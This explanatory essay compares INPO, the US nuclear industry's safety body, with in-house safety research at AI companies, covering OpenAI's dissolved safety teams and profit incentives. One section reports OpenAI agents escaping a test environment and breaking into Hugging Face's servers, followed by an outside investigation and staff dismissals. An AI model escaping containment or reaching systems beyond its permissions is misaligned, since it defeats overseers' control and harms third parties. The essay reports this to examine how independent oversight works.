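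INPO has no legal authority, but it influences people who can hurt a utility. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains that INPO sends its evaluations to an insurance company owned by the utilities. Government inspectors must read them too but may not base official action on them. Devanney, who admires INPO, thinks a plant outside it would find it almost impossible to get insurance. When some members challenged INPO in its first five years, senior executives conducted a review and gave it more authority, according to slides published by CSIS.

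### Has INPO made reactors safer?

INPO reports that at the end of 2024 the median American plant was available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, while workers' radiation doses and accident rates were near record lows. The United States has had no other accident like Three Mile Island. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so the utilities had a financial reason to follow INPO's advice.

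It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no American plants outside it for comparison. The government also tightened its own rules after 1979, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants.

INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO and the government had been inspecting the plant for years.

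The public can't check INPO's work because its reports are confidential. INPO says staff would be less candid if outsiders could read them. But GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the government decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended publishing such notices anyway.

Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. It thought the industry's standard-setter, the American Petroleum Institute, could not do the job reliably because it was also the industry's main lobbyist, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. INPO, by contrast, does not take part in public campaigns for nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* adds that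 only 26 utilities owned American reactors at the time, so each could monitor the others.

New reactor companies may weaken INPO's position. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Of the others, Oklo hoped to join within the year, and Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit. These companies have no fleet of working reactors that an accident elsewhere could close. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts also don't pay into the shared accident fund, so they lack one of the financial ties between utilities. Insurers may still push the new companies to join.

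### Companies that study their own models

AI companies pay for much of the research on whether their own models are safe. Their researchers can study a model before its release, use more computing power than a university could afford, and ask colleagues to fix the problems they find. Some of this work also improves the product, because customers want a model that reliably does what they ask.

The leading companies don't publish comparable safety budgets. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, inside and outside the companies, but the industry has grown a great deal since then. Companies' promises are weak evidence of what they actually spend on safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. It dissolved the team the following year, and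 people familiar with the work said the team had never received anything close to that share.

Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Some of them moved to Anthropic to do similar work. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. This could bring safety checks closer to the engineers or leave nobody clearly responsible for those checks.

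A company can get the research results it wants without falsifying them, by choosing the questions and deciding what to publish. The makers of leaded petrol could do this with much of the research they funded. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over which work on AI's risks it considered fit to publish. He left as a critic of the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

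### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

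OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

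Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, adds that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while Korbak worked on it. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she later asked the IT department to remove her access, that it didn't, and that she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

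Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He says that senior managers knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three deny leaking a story about a new OpenAI model to the press. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

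Both accounts could be partly true. An AI company has secrets rivals would like to know, and Korbak may have told METR more than his managers wanted, even if he thought the rules allowed it. But OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it was enforcing an ordinary rule or removing inconvenient staff.

In 2024 OpenAI fired two other researchers who had worked on safety, for alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. We can't tell from five cases whether the company singles out safety staff unless we also know how many other people it has dismissed for the same reason. The dismissals could do harm even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers, because employees who don't know what they may tell an outside investigator will probably say less.

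### When does profit pay for safety?

A company has a financial reason to take a precaution if it costs less than the loss the company itself expects to avoid. Suppose a test would cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one in a million. The test is worth $100 million to society, but a company worth $1 trillion would value it at only $1 million, because the company can lose at most its own worth. It would count the full cost of a $1 billion scandal. Companies seeking profit will therefore pay to prevent embarrassing failures much more readily than to prevent the very worst ones. The people who run the company would also suffer in a global disaster, but they may believe that a competitor would take the risk anyway.

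INPO worked under conditions that AI companies only partly share.

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the others | Yes, through public fear and a shared fund | Partly, but rivals may also gain its customers |
| Outsiders can inspect | INPO and the government | METR by invitation, the European Commission by law |
| Somebody can act on a bad result | Insurers and a regulator that can close the plant | The European Commission, but no American licensing body |
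| Small failures give warning | Often, as unplanned shutdowns | Sometimes, as at Hugging Face |

Safety research is most likely to be only for show when the company chooses the questions, controls publication, can dismiss the researchers, and loses nothing if the results are bad. Research can still be useful when its findings are secret. Reports by INPO, the US nuclear power industry's safety body, are secret, but the utilities' insurer reads them and can charge a badly run plant more. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI much like that of its employees. If OpenAI keeps the promise, evaluators such as METR will see much more, but they still won't be able to raise the company's insurance premium or stop it from releasing a model.
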